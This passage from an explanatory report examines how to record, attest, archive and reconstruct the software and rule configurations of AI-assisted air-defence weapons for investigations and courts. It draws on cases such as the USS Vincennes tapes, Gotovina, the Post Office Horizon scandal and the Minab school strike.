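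The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a failed power supply, and did not answer the encrypted signal. If the fault also disabled Mode 1, the missing codes would have made no difference. The board still concluded that their absence made the accident more likely.

Comparing the authorised and loaded configurations would have exposed the missing codes, but probably not the broad criteria, because nothing in the board's findings suggests that anyone had altered them. An investigator therefore has to establish which settings the weapon had loaded and, separately, whether those settings were appropriate.

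### Attestation

An attestation is a signed report from a device stating which software and settings it has loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) describe the general design in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF as RFC 9334. A device, the "attester", produces evidence about itself. A "verifier" compares the evidence with the values the device should report, called reference values, and sends its verdict to a "relying party", which decides what to let the device do.

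In the invented battery, the engagement computer would be the attester and a computer at headquarters the verifier. The reference values would come from the manifest the officers signed. The relying party could be the missile launcher, which would accept firing commands only from an engagement computer with a good verdict from the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar use in power grids and chemical plants, where dangerous equipment would accept commands only from devices that pass attestation.

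The difficulty is that a program someone has tampered with can report the hash of the approved version. Measured start-up addresses this by having each layer of software hash the next one before starting it. The first layer is code in read-only memory, which an intruder cannot easily change. A security chip can combine the results in a register, `r`, much as a log chains its entries:

```
r_1 = H( 0   || H(loader) )
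r_2 = H( r_1 || H(operating system) )
r_3 = H( r_2 || H(engagement software) )
r_4 = H( r_3 || H(rule file, classifier, lists, defaults) )
```

Programs can add to the register but cannot reset it without restarting the machine. Suppose an intruder alters the engagement software so that it reports version 41 while applying a distance of 300 metres. The operating system has already added the altered program's hash at the third step, so the final value is wrong whatever the program reports. The chip signs the value with a key that the other software cannot read.

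An intruder could also record a good report and send it again later. To prevent this, the verifier can send an unpredictable number, a nonce, for the chip to sign along with the register. The signature then proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the number. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have collected the values long before it signed them. If the battery measures its files only at start-up and then loads version 42 without restarting, a report signed a week later could still describe version 41. The battery therefore has to measure again each time it loads a file.

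Another method suits batteries with poor communications. Headquarters broadcasts a fresh marker at intervals, such as once an hour, and each battery includes the latest one in its reports. Only headquarters needs a reliable clock. A report that contains the 15:00 marker was written at 15:00 or later. If the battery was in contact at 16:00, the report was probably not written much after 16:00.

Commanders must also decide how long a good verdict stays valid. If the launcher requires one less than 12 hours old, an enemy can disarm the battery by jamming its radio for a day. With no limit, the battery could operate for weeks on rules that headquarters has withdrawn. One compromise is for the battery to check itself against the last signed manifest and display any mismatch to its crew. Such a warning might have helped the Patriot crew in 2003, because it needs no link to headquarters.

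The reports also need protection. Birkholz and colleagues point out that such reports help an attacker find devices with weak software, and an enemy could use them to find the battery with the shortest no-fire distance. Anyone who extracts the signing key from the chip can forge reports, so the design also depends on the factory that installed the key.

### How carmakers deliver updates

A modern car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and the software loaded on any of them may differ from what the carmaker authorised. Uptane is an open design for delivering software updates to these computers securely. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed it with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, and it became an industry standard in 2019.

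Each computer in the car signs a statement of what it has installed. The car's main unit collects these statements and sends them to a server called the director, which looks up which files that car should have and signs a list of them. A second server, the image repository, holds a signed list of every file the manufacturer has released. The director's signing key has to be online because the director responds to cars continuously, but the manufacturer can keep the most important keys for the image repository offline. A computer that performs the full check installs a file only if both servers list the same hash for it.

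Someone who breaks into the director therefore cannot make those computers install a file the intruder created, but could still send them a genuine file that is wrong for the car. The smallest computers may check only the director's signature, so they have less protection.

For the invented force, the image repository would hold every rule file and manifest that the officers have signed, and the director would assign one to each battery. Headquarters would base its list of which battery has which version on the batteries' own signed statements. The officers' signatures cover the units and area each file applies to, so someone who broke into the director could not make a battery elsewhere accept the southern theatre's file.

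Uptane also deals with attackers who block updates to keep a car on old software. Its signed lists expire, so a car that receives no new ones can detect the problem. Jamming can likewise keep a battery on old rules, even if the enemy doesn't know that an update is due. The battery should also switch to a new configuration only after it has received and checked every file. Otherwise, a lost connection could leave it running version 42 of the rules with a classifier that nobody had tested with them.

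### Source code and the program built from it

Reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, but the battery runs a program that other software built from that text. The program may not match the source code that the reviewers read.

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, looked into why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He found a hidden back door in the two latest releases. It would have let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected machines. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping the project and had gained the authority to publish its releases.

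Part of the hidden code was disguised as test data in the project's public repository, but the instructions that activated it during the build were only in the packaged releases, so someone reading the public source would not have found them. The signatures on the releases were genuine, because Jia Tan was by then an authorised maintainer. Freund raised the alarm before the releases reached most of the stable versions of Linux that companies run on their servers.

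Reproducible builds can reveal such a difference. Two independent teams build the program from the same source with the same tools and compare hashes. Ordinary builds often fail this test for innocent reasons, such as a date or folder name that the tools insert into the program, so engineers first have to remove these variations. The teams must also start from the reviewed source. In the XZ case, anyone who rebuilt from the packaged release would have reproduced the back door exactly.

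A government laboratory could build version 7.3 of the invented battery's engagement software from the source that weapons reviewers had examined, and accept the contractor's copy only if the hashes matched. Matching hashes would not reveal a mistake in the source that the reviewers had missed. The method also works less well for classifiers, because training the same model twice on the same data can give slightly different numbers if parallel processors add values in a different order. Engineers may therefore be unable to recreate a trained model, so an archive has to keep the model itself.

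### Three programs in one flight

Attestation describes a weapon as it was at its last report. An aircraft can change programs between reports, as Northrop Grumman demonstrated over Mojave, California, on 15 April 2026. Its Talon IQ testbed is a crewed jet, the Model 437 Vanguard, with software that can fly missions. Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ testbed hot-swaps AI brains mid-flight* (2026) reports that the company's Prism software ran the mission and handed tasks called "skills", such as flying a combat air patrol, to programs from Applied Intuition and Accelint. Separate software handled the flight controls throughout, and a human pilot was aboard as a backup.

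Public accounts of Northrop Grumman's three-hour Talon IQ flight disagree about the order in which different companies' programs controlled the jet. McDonald (2026), in *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap*, reports that control passed from Prism to Accelint, then to Applied Intuition and back to Prism. Northrop Grumman's press release, republished by EDR Magazine as *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight with Applied Intuition* (2026), describes a swap from Applied Intuition to Accelint, and the Lieber Institute gives the same order. Northrop Grumman presumably has exact logs, but if the jet had hit something halfway through the flight, an outsider with only these accounts could not have told which company's program was in control.

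The record has to show which program or programs were active. A list of loaded software is not enough, because all three programs were aboard and ready to take over. On this flight, Prism stayed in charge of the mission while a partner's program performed a task. Breaking Defense reports that on a flight in March, Prism instead handed full control to Shield AI's Hivemind, which flew simulated attacks on targets. Northrop Grumman's Dan Salluce also told reporters that Prism could select a partner's skill to suit the mission. The rules for that selection therefore need a version and a hash as well, because changing them could change which program makes a decision.

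The problem also arises outside aircraft. In a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents. They add that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

The simplest safeguard is to put the configuration's hash in every engagement record, as in this invented example:

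```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: engagement record, battery B
sequence_number:    20417
time_utc:           2026-06-01 18:10:22
last_hq_marker:     2026-06-01 15:00
manifest_hash:      93fe...
active_programs:    [engagement_software 7.3, classifier 12]
track:              armed_drone, score 0.96
nearest_site_m:     540
software_decision:  offer_to_operator
operator_decision:  fire
```

If each log record includes a hash of the rule configuration, an investigator can look up the configuration directly instead of inferring it from update times. The software should compute the hash from the configuration in memory, since someone may have replaced the stored files after it loaded them. It should also write a record when it holds fire, because otherwise nobody can later count the tracks that a looser version of the rules would have offered for engagement.

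### When a rule applied and when the log learned of it

Without a hash in the engagement record, an investigator has to use timestamps to establish which rules were in force. Each log entry needs both an effective time, when the rule applied in the field, and a record time, when it was entered in the log. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time.

The following case is invented and separate from the change record for Battery 3. Version 42 is due to take effect on two batteries at 16:00 on 1 June. Battery A loads it at 16:05. Battery B has been out of contact since 15:30 and does not receive it. At 16:10 a clerk at headquarters, assuming that the update has gone to plan, enters version 42 for battery B from 16:00. Battery B fires at 18:10. It regains contact at 19:40 and loads version 42 at 19:42. The next morning the clerk sees the mistake and corrects the log. Leaving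 out older entries, it now contains:

| Entry | Battery | Version | In force from | In force until | Entered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 42 | 1 June, 16:05 | Open | 1 June, 16:06 | Open |
| 2 | B | 42 | 1 June, 16:00 | Open | 1 June, 16:10 | 2 June, 09:00 |
| 3 | B | 41 | 4 May, 06:00 | 1 June, 19:42 | 2 June, 09:00 | Open |
| 4 | B | 42 | 1 June, 19:42 | Open | 2 June, 09:00 | Open |

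Entry 2 remains in the log. The software adds the time of its withdrawal as a later record so that the log's hashes still match. The database stores "open" as a date far in the future. At noon on 2 June, an investigator asks which version governed battery B's shot.

```
-- INVENTED EXAMPLE
SELECT version FROM loaded_versions
WHERE battery = 'B'
  AND in_force_from  <= '2026-06-01 18:10'
  AND in_force_until >  '2026-06-01 18:10'
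  AND entered        <= '2026-06-02 12:00'
  AND withdrawn      >  '2026-06-02 12:00';
-- result: 41
```

The first two time conditions select the moment of the shot, and the last two select the state of the log at noon on 2 June. If the investigator changes the last two times to 20:00 on 1 June, the query returns 42, because entry 2 had not yet been corrected. Battery B fired under version 41, but an officer at headquarters who checked the log that evening would have believed that it was using version 42. If that officer had warned a neighbouring unit's pilots to stay clear of the wider area, the warning would have been reasonable on the information available. If the clerk had overwritten the mistake, nobody could have reconstructed what the log showed that evening.

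In this case the battery that missed the update was using the stricter rules. Missing an update that tightens the rules is more dangerous. If version 43 had restored the 500-metre distance while battery B was out of contact, the battery would have kept firing at 300 metres without authority until version 42 expired.

A clock error can change the result of the query. If battery B's clock had been two hours slow, the shot recorded at 18:10 would actually have been fired at 20:10, after the battery had loaded version 42. Time zones make such errors more likely. The RAF's Tornado was shot down at 02:48 on 23 March local time, which was 23:48 on 22 March in another time zone.

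If the same slow clock stamped both the shot and the loading of version 42, their order would still be correct. Comparing the battery's time for the shot with headquarters' time for the update can give the wrong order. Sequence numbers avoid this comparison, because a shot numbered 20417 came before a loading numbered 20423 whatever the clock displayed. The hourly marker also helps, because Battery B was back in contact by 20:00 and a shot at 20:10 should have carried the 20:00 marker, but the record has the one from 15:00. Headquarters can also compare clocks whenever a battery regains contact and log the difference.

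Small clock errors matter more for battery A. If its gun recorder stamped a shot at 16:07 but ran five minutes fast, the shot took place at 16:02, three minutes before version 42 arrived. Then only the sequence number or the hash can establish which version was in force.

### Rebuilding the decision

Suppose battery B's shot at 18:10 brought down a light aircraft. The investigators must first preserve the evidence. They stop automatic updates so that the battery does not overwrite its files, and copy the contents of its memory before anyone switches it off. They hash each copy as they make it, have a second person sign for it, and work only on the copies. They also secure evidence outside the battery, including radio recordings, the neighbouring units' radar data and the hashes that witnesses hold.

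They next identify the configuration from the manifest hash in the engagement record. If the record has no hash, they use the query and the battery's last attestation, and state how certain the result is. They fetch each component from the archive, recompute its hash and compare it with the manifest. The officers' signatures and the log's proofs show whether headquarters had approved the configuration and whether anyone has changed the entry since.

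With the right files, the investigators can rebuild the system in a laboratory, preferably on the same type of processor. Before using it on the incident, they should test it on a case where they already know the results. They could feed it the battery's recordings from the previous day and check that it makes the same decisions the battery did. If several decisions differ, they have missed a component.

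The investigators then replay the recording of the incident. If the rebuilt system gives the light aircraft a score of 0.96 at 540 metres from the nearest listed site, and offers the aircraft to the operator at the moment given in the record, the match is good evidence for both the record and the rebuilt system. If the rebuilt system holds fire instead, they have to find out whether the record was false, a component was wrong or part of the sensor data was missing.

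Finally, they test whether another version would have decided differently. Replaying the incident with version 42 gives the same result, since the track meets its limits too. An investigator who stopped there might conclude that no change to the rules had mattered. But the engineers had replaced classifier 11 with classifier 12 in April, and the old model gives this aircraft a score of only 0.91:

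| Invented replay | Classifier 11, score 0.91 | Classifier 12, score 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 41 | Hold fire | Offer to operator |
| Version 42 | Offer to operator | Offer to operator |

Under version 41, the battery offered the aircraft as a target only because of the new classifier. With the old classifier, it would have done so only under version 42. The investigators therefore have to replay the incident with every combination of the old and new versions of recently changed components. Six such components give 64 combinations, which software can replay overnight if each takes a few minutes.

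Replay also works for settings that nobody has changed. Engineers with the radar recording and the battery's software could have replayed the Tornado's approach against criteria limited to the missiles Iraq had. That would have tested directly whether the tighter criteria the board wanted would have prevented the shot.

These results show only what the software would have offered, not whether battery B's operator would have approved the same target if the screen had displayed a lower score.

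### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter diving towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his report is part of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

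The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded data from its radar, command and weapons computers on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July, and a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day. The laboratory copied everything except less than 1% of one tape that it considered non-critical, and sent its first results on 8 July. The tapes contradicted what the ship had reported on the evening of the incident:

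| | Ship's report | Tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | Climbing from take-off to 13,500 feet |
| Speed | 445 knots | 383 knots at the moment of impact |
| Identification signal | Military code 1100 and civilian code 6675 | Civilian code 6760 only |

The investigators built a timeline of the seven minutes from detection to impact. They underlined events taken from the tapes to distinguish them from those taken from testimony and written logs, and noted that some times were estimates. The timeline therefore shows, minute by minute, where a sailor remembered one altitude and the system recorded another.

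They could explain some of the differences. One operator recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was six miles away, but had the timing wrong. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The military code may also have been real. An operator had selected the airliner on his identification equipment as it took off from Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian air force also used. The symbol on his screen followed the aircraft, but for almost 90 seconds the equipment kept accepting replies from the area around the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. The main system did not always match replies on this equipment to a track, so the operator could have seen a code that the tapes did not associate with the airliner. The recorded data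 was right about the aircraft but did not contain everything the crew saw.

The reports of falling altitude were harder to explain. The sailor who made most of them had a display that should have shown the aircraft climbing. He may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Several others on the ship also remembered a descent, though they may have got the idea from him.

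Witnesses on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, remembered the aircraft climbing, which supported the tapes, but they recalled its code variously as 6700, 6707 and 6710. The investigators had no tapes from other ships. On Vincennes, they could not extract data from the displays that the captain and two of his senior officers used, so nobody could establish what information those three had called up. They also lacked the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage, which only Iran could have supplied.

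Aegis operators could enter "doctrine", preset instructions that closely resemble a rule file and that the command system applied automatically. The analysts checked which of these the crew had entered and enabled. In the public copy, the heading for combat systems doctrine has nothing under it, and censors removed most of the section on rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot check the findings.

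The reviewers disagreed about whether the captain would have fired if the reports had been accurate. Fogarty thought that he might not have if he had relied only on the combat system's data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter. The tapes could not resolve the disagreement because a person had made the decision to fire.

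Crowe had also given the public the first official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Officials often have only a first report in the hours after a shooting, but they should label it as testimony until someone has read the recordings.

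### What investigators may be unable to rebuild

If an enemy destroys battery B at 18:15, the record of its last shot may be lost with it, and investigators would have to rely on records held elsewhere. The battery's last report before losing contact, at 15:30, would show version 41, and the update server's records would show that it never collected version 42. Together these would be strong evidence that the battery was still using version 41, though someone could have loaded version 42 by hand. A missile or attack drone normally destroys itself, so its launcher should record the manifest hash before release and keep receiving the weapon's decisions for as long as the link lasts.

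Missing sensor data limits the replay. Raw radar signals and video take up a lot of space, so a recorder may store only the track and the classifier's score. Investigators can then test version 41 against version 42, since both apply limits to the score, but not classifier 11 against classifier 12, since each model has to process the original signals. The invented table of four outcomes would shrink to a single column. The recorder could keep the raw data in a loop and save the ten minutes before and after every offer to the operator. That would leave out armed drones that the battery wrongly ignored, so the recorder should also save the raw data for some of the tracks the battery rejected.

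Some software can produce different outputs from the same input. A classifier may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the rounding can move a score from 0.9501 to 0.9499, which is enough to turn an offer into a hold under version 41. Other programs make random choices on purpose, or depend on which of two messages arrives first. Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of calculations and recording every random number, though this usually makes the software slower.

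If replays still give different results, investigators can run many of them and report how often each result occurs. Suppose the rebuilt system offers the light aircraft to the operator in 620 of 1,000 runs under version 41 and in all 1,000 under version 42. Investigators can conclude that the aircraft was close to the old limit and well inside the new one, but not that the system would have held fire under version 41 on the day.

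If a model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may have updated or withdrawn it by the time an inquiry opens. The hash in the engagement record would then identify a file that the investigators cannot obtain. The force therefore has to secure an archived copy by contract before it first uses the model.

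## How investigators and courts use the records

After investigators reconstruct a weapon's decision, someone has to decide whether anybody is to blame for it, and a change record is evidence on that question. The record can also show whether the armed force had to open an investigation.

### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected persons, and to try them or hand them over to another state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that states must investigate all war crimes allegedly committed by their own nationals or forces. These rules give little guidance on how to run an investigation.

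In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of armed conflict, published non-binding *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*. They separate criminal investigations, for suspected war crimes, from administrative ones, which cover other violations and faults in procedures. In both, investigators should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt. The guidelines also ask armed forces to record their operations routinely, because an investigator can't create those records afterwards. A wrongly set no-fire distance would usually begin as an administrative matter, but would become a criminal one if the log suggested that someone had shortened the distance to hit civilians.

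The US Department of Defense's 2020 directive on its law of war programme requires commanders to report "reportable incidents" up the chain of command. These are incidents that a commander or other responsible official determines, on credible information, may involve a war crime or another violation of the law of war. A 2023 instruction on civilian harm has a different test, which is whether a US operation more likely than not harmed civilians. A lawful strike can therefore need a civilian harm assessment without being a reportable incident. The civilian harm policies remain formally in place, but the resources for them have shrunk drastically since early 2025, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

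An undetected edit can keep a reportable incident from being reported. If someone cuts the hypothetical battery's minimum distance from 500 metres to 300 without approval, a shot at 350 metres looks normal on the battery's screen, and the commander has no credible information of a problem. Software that compares the configuration hash in every engagement record with the approved versions would provide that information within minutes.

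### Who answers for a shot under version 42

The following incident is invented. On 20 March 2026, nine days after version 42 took effect, Battery 3's classifier labels a light aircraft an armed drone, with a score of 0.91. The aircraft is 340 metres from the clinic and 450 metres above the ground. The operator confirms the shot. The pilot dies, and falling wreckage kills a patient. Version 41 would have blocked the shot on both score and distance.

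The operator acted within the limits in force, and the acknowledgement log shows whether the operator knew those limits had changed. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), an order excuses a subordinate from a war crime only if the subordinate was legally bound to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A rule allowing shots at armed drones 300 metres from a clinic would probably not be manifestly unlawful. The change record cannot show what the operator saw or thought. If the screen also displayed a civilian identification signal, the operator would have more to explain.

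Investigators would compare the editor's work with the source order. If ROEAUTH 017 granted 300 metres and the editor entered 300, the editor entered that number correctly. But the legal advice relied on a debris estimate for interceptions below 400 metres, and the rule file has no altitude setting. If the record shows that the crew was responsible for applying the 400-metre limit, investigators would ask whether the crew had received it. If nobody was made responsible for it, the fault lies with the people who released the file.

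The written condition protects the legal adviser, whose advice did not cover an interception at 450 metres. Courts have seldom convicted lawyers for their advice, though in 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, the German high command's chief lawyer, for helping to draft criminal orders.

A commander can be liable for an order or for failing to control subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test. Its appeals judges held in the *Čelebići* case in 2001 that a superior "had reason to know" only if available information gave notice of the crimes, and that neglecting to look for such information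 was not enough.

Either test requires a crime by a subordinate. If the operator honestly mistook the aircraft for a drone, there was probably no crime, and investigators turn to the task force commander's own decision to approve version 42. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The commander had learned from the change record about the two light aircraft in the test, the civil affairs officer's objection, and the reasons for going ahead.

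Judges assess such decisions on what the commander knew at the time. In 1948 another Nuremberg tribunal acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, if wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue his own. The record time therefore matters. If staff entered the test results before the approval at 16:20 on 10 March, the commander could have read them. If they entered them on 12 March, the results don't show what the commander knew when signing, but they do bear on the decision to leave version 42 in force. Reports of near misses are also evidence of what the commander knew. A commander who received three reports of light aircraft on operators' screens in the first week, and kept the threshold at 0.90, would find it much harder to claim that the fourth was unexpected.

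The contractor's liability depends on national law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter with an escape hatch that opened outwards, the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from claims over design defects on three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The manifest helps establish the second condition because it shows whether classifier 12 was the model the force had accepted. For the third, the record needs to include what the supplier disclosed about light aircraft when it delivered the model.

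The state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an unauthorised editor. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute official conduct to the state even when an official exceeds orders. The conduct must still breach the law, and an honest and reasonable mistake may not. A state that keeps a good record might use it to prove that its precautions were reasonable, but the record might also show that they were not.

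### What makes a log usable as evidence

International criminal courts admit evidence fairly freely. The Yugoslavia tribunal's rules let judges admit any relevant evidence they considered probative, so a dispute about a weapon's log would mostly concern how much weight it deserved. National courts are often stricter. In US federal courts, a party must offer enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party says it is. For computer output, the party can do this by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. Since December 2017, a qualified person can also certify such records in writing, and can certify a copy by comparing its hash with the original's.

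The invented archivist could therefore prove authenticity with a hash comparison, the officers' signatures and the log's proofs. Completeness is harder to prove because the archivist must show that nothing is missing. A lawyer for the dead patient's family would ask for the refusals, the objections, the withdrawn entries and the administrators' own access records, as well as the approval of version 42. An unbroken sequence of entries is partial evidence of completeness, but it doesn't rule out events that nobody logged. The force therefore also has to explain every way someone could change the battery's behaviour, and which of those ways leave an entry.

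Custody means accounting for the evidence between the weapon and the courtroom, as the courier and the laboratory did with the tapes from USS Vincennes. A gap in that account matters less if an independent witness already holds a hash of the evidence, but a radar recording that nobody hashed before it left the battery lacks that protection.

A judge also needs someone to explain what a score of 0.91 means. The best-informed person may be the contractor's engineer, whose employer could lose the case. An independent expert therefore needs access to the software, the known faults and the test data. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. Under the rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony.

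The consequences of a missing record depend on the type of case and who lost it. In US federal civil cases, a court can order measures to cure the harm when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information. It can also tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, so a missing log will often help the accused. A headquarters that keeps the log therefore has less reason to preserve it when its own commander is the accused.

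States have sometimes withheld military orders from courts without hurting their case. In the *Corfu Channel* case, which followed the mining of two British warships off Albania in 1946, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for the naval orders behind the ships' passage. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The court noted the refusal in its 1949 judgment but declined to draw any conclusion from it that conflicted with the ships' actual conduct.

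### The missing artillery records in *Gotovina*

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region from Serb forces in Operation Storm. General Ante Gotovina had ordered his artillery to put Knin and several other towns under fire. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal read this as an order to shell the towns themselves. The wording also allowed the reading given by Gotovina's artillery chief, who testified that the gunners had understood it to mean military targets they had already selected within the towns.

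Records of what each gun had aimed at, and when, could have helped settle the matter. In 2008, prosecutors began asking the tribunal to order Croatia to produce its artillery documents. Croatia handed over some and reported on its searches for the rest, and the parties disputed which of the missing documents had ever existed. The trial judges declined to issue a binding order in July 2010, when the existence and whereabouts of many documents were still uncertain.

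The judges therefore had to infer the targets largely from where shells landed. In their April 2011 judgment, they treated a shell that fell within 200 metres of a military target as possibly aimed at it, and shells that fell farther away as evidence of an attack on civilian areas. They found unlawful attacks on four towns based on this analysis, the wording of the order and other evidence. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

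In November 2012, the appeals judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two. They found that the trial judges had heard that wind, temperature and weapon type affect accuracy, but had not linked the 200-metre margin to any evidence. The majority held that without that margin, the pattern of impacts could not prove that the army had aimed at civilians, partly because some shells might have been meant for moving vehicles. The dissenting judges objected that the majority had failed to weigh the remaining evidence as a whole.

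Without the records, the court relied on a distance that nobody could justify. The acquittal does not show that anyone hid or destroyed them, and complete records might have supported either side. In the invented clinic case, a court without the battery's log would also have to work backwards from the wreckage. Wreckage drifts and scatters as it falls, so its position would be a poor guide to whether the no-fire distance had been 500 metres or 300.

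### Remote changes to Post Office accounts

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for British Post Office branches from around 2000. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster running the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of people. Since 2000, English criminal courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so the accused had to find such evidence in a system they could not inspect.

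More than 500 claimants challenged Horizon in *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the original version was "not remotely robust" and that its faults could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version, some insertions could look as if someone at the branch had made them. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible.

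The logs could not fully show how Fujitsu had used that power. For several years, they recorded when its most privileged users logged on and off but not what those users did in between. From such a log, an investigator can establish that somebody had the opportunity to change an account, but not whether anyone did or what they changed.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. Each prosecution had depended on Horizon's data, and the Post Office had failed to investigate the system properly or to disclose what it knew of the faults. The judgment cites a barrister's 2013 warning to the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without disclosing bugs he knew about. The court did not have to determine what caused the shortfall in every branch. It upheld three other convictions because Horizon's reliability had not been essential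 to those cases.

An operator on trial after the hypothetical shot would be in a similar position to the subpostmasters if the main evidence were a log line reading "operator confirmed". The defence would need to know whether an administrator or the contractor could write that line, whether the software had ever recorded a confirmation nobody had given, and what the privileged users had done that day. If the court presumed the log was correct, the operator would have to find this out alone. The force controls the system, so it should have to prove that the log is reliable.

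### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, and the missile was American, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

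Most public information about the data behind the strike comes from unnamed officials. Just Security wrote in July that, according to the most recent reporting, commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Newsweek also cites press reports that blame over-reliance on AI. The US military had used Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir, to help select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But no public finding attributes the strike to an AI error, and Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

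The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had put off a separate review of the intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) attributes its account to officials involved in the inquiry, but PressTV is Iranian state media and the inquiry's documents are not public, so the account needs independent confirmation.

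Nothing published suggests that anyone had altered a rule of engagement. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the failure is closer to applying an unchanged rule to a bad list. The useful records would then be the date of the last imagery of the site, the date an analyst last confirmed what the building was, the warnings, and the names of those who received them. The invented battery's manifest would not supply all of this. Its version date for the protected-site list, 9 March 2026, is the day somebody last saved the list, and some entries may be ten years old, so each entry needs its own date of last verification.

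### Record-keeping duties in American bills

On 4 June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" detailed enough for a review after an engagement. It would also set up an incident repository. Staff would have to report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and any case in which a system selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired.

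This duty would reach further than the notification laws on autonomous weapons because it also applies to any "artificial intelligence capability". It would cover the invented battery's classifier even though a person confirms every shot. "Decision logic" could reasonably include the threshold and distance that applied to the shot on 20 March. But the bill does not expressly require a record of who changed the distance from 500 metres to 300, on what authority or why. It sets no retention period, and its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

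The bill's testing rules come closest to covering changes. Weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision would need retesting after any "significant software update" or change in operating environment. The bill doesn't define "significant", and the hypothetical battery would be exempt because it has a human operator. Training would also have to keep pace with software updates.

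The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of Kelly's text in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Arms Control Today reports that the committee's version requires records of target selection data and logic. According to Just Security, section 1647 covers the incident repository and section 1653 requires a clear human chain of command. The House bill is less detailed. Its section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and section 1524 would require the Pentagon's updated autonomy policy to address "auditability, traceability, and accountability". Pentagon officials could interpret those words as requiring a log of rule changes, but records of engagements alone could also satisfy them. In Just Security's assessment, the Senate proposals give little guidance on what a force must keep to reconstruct a decision.

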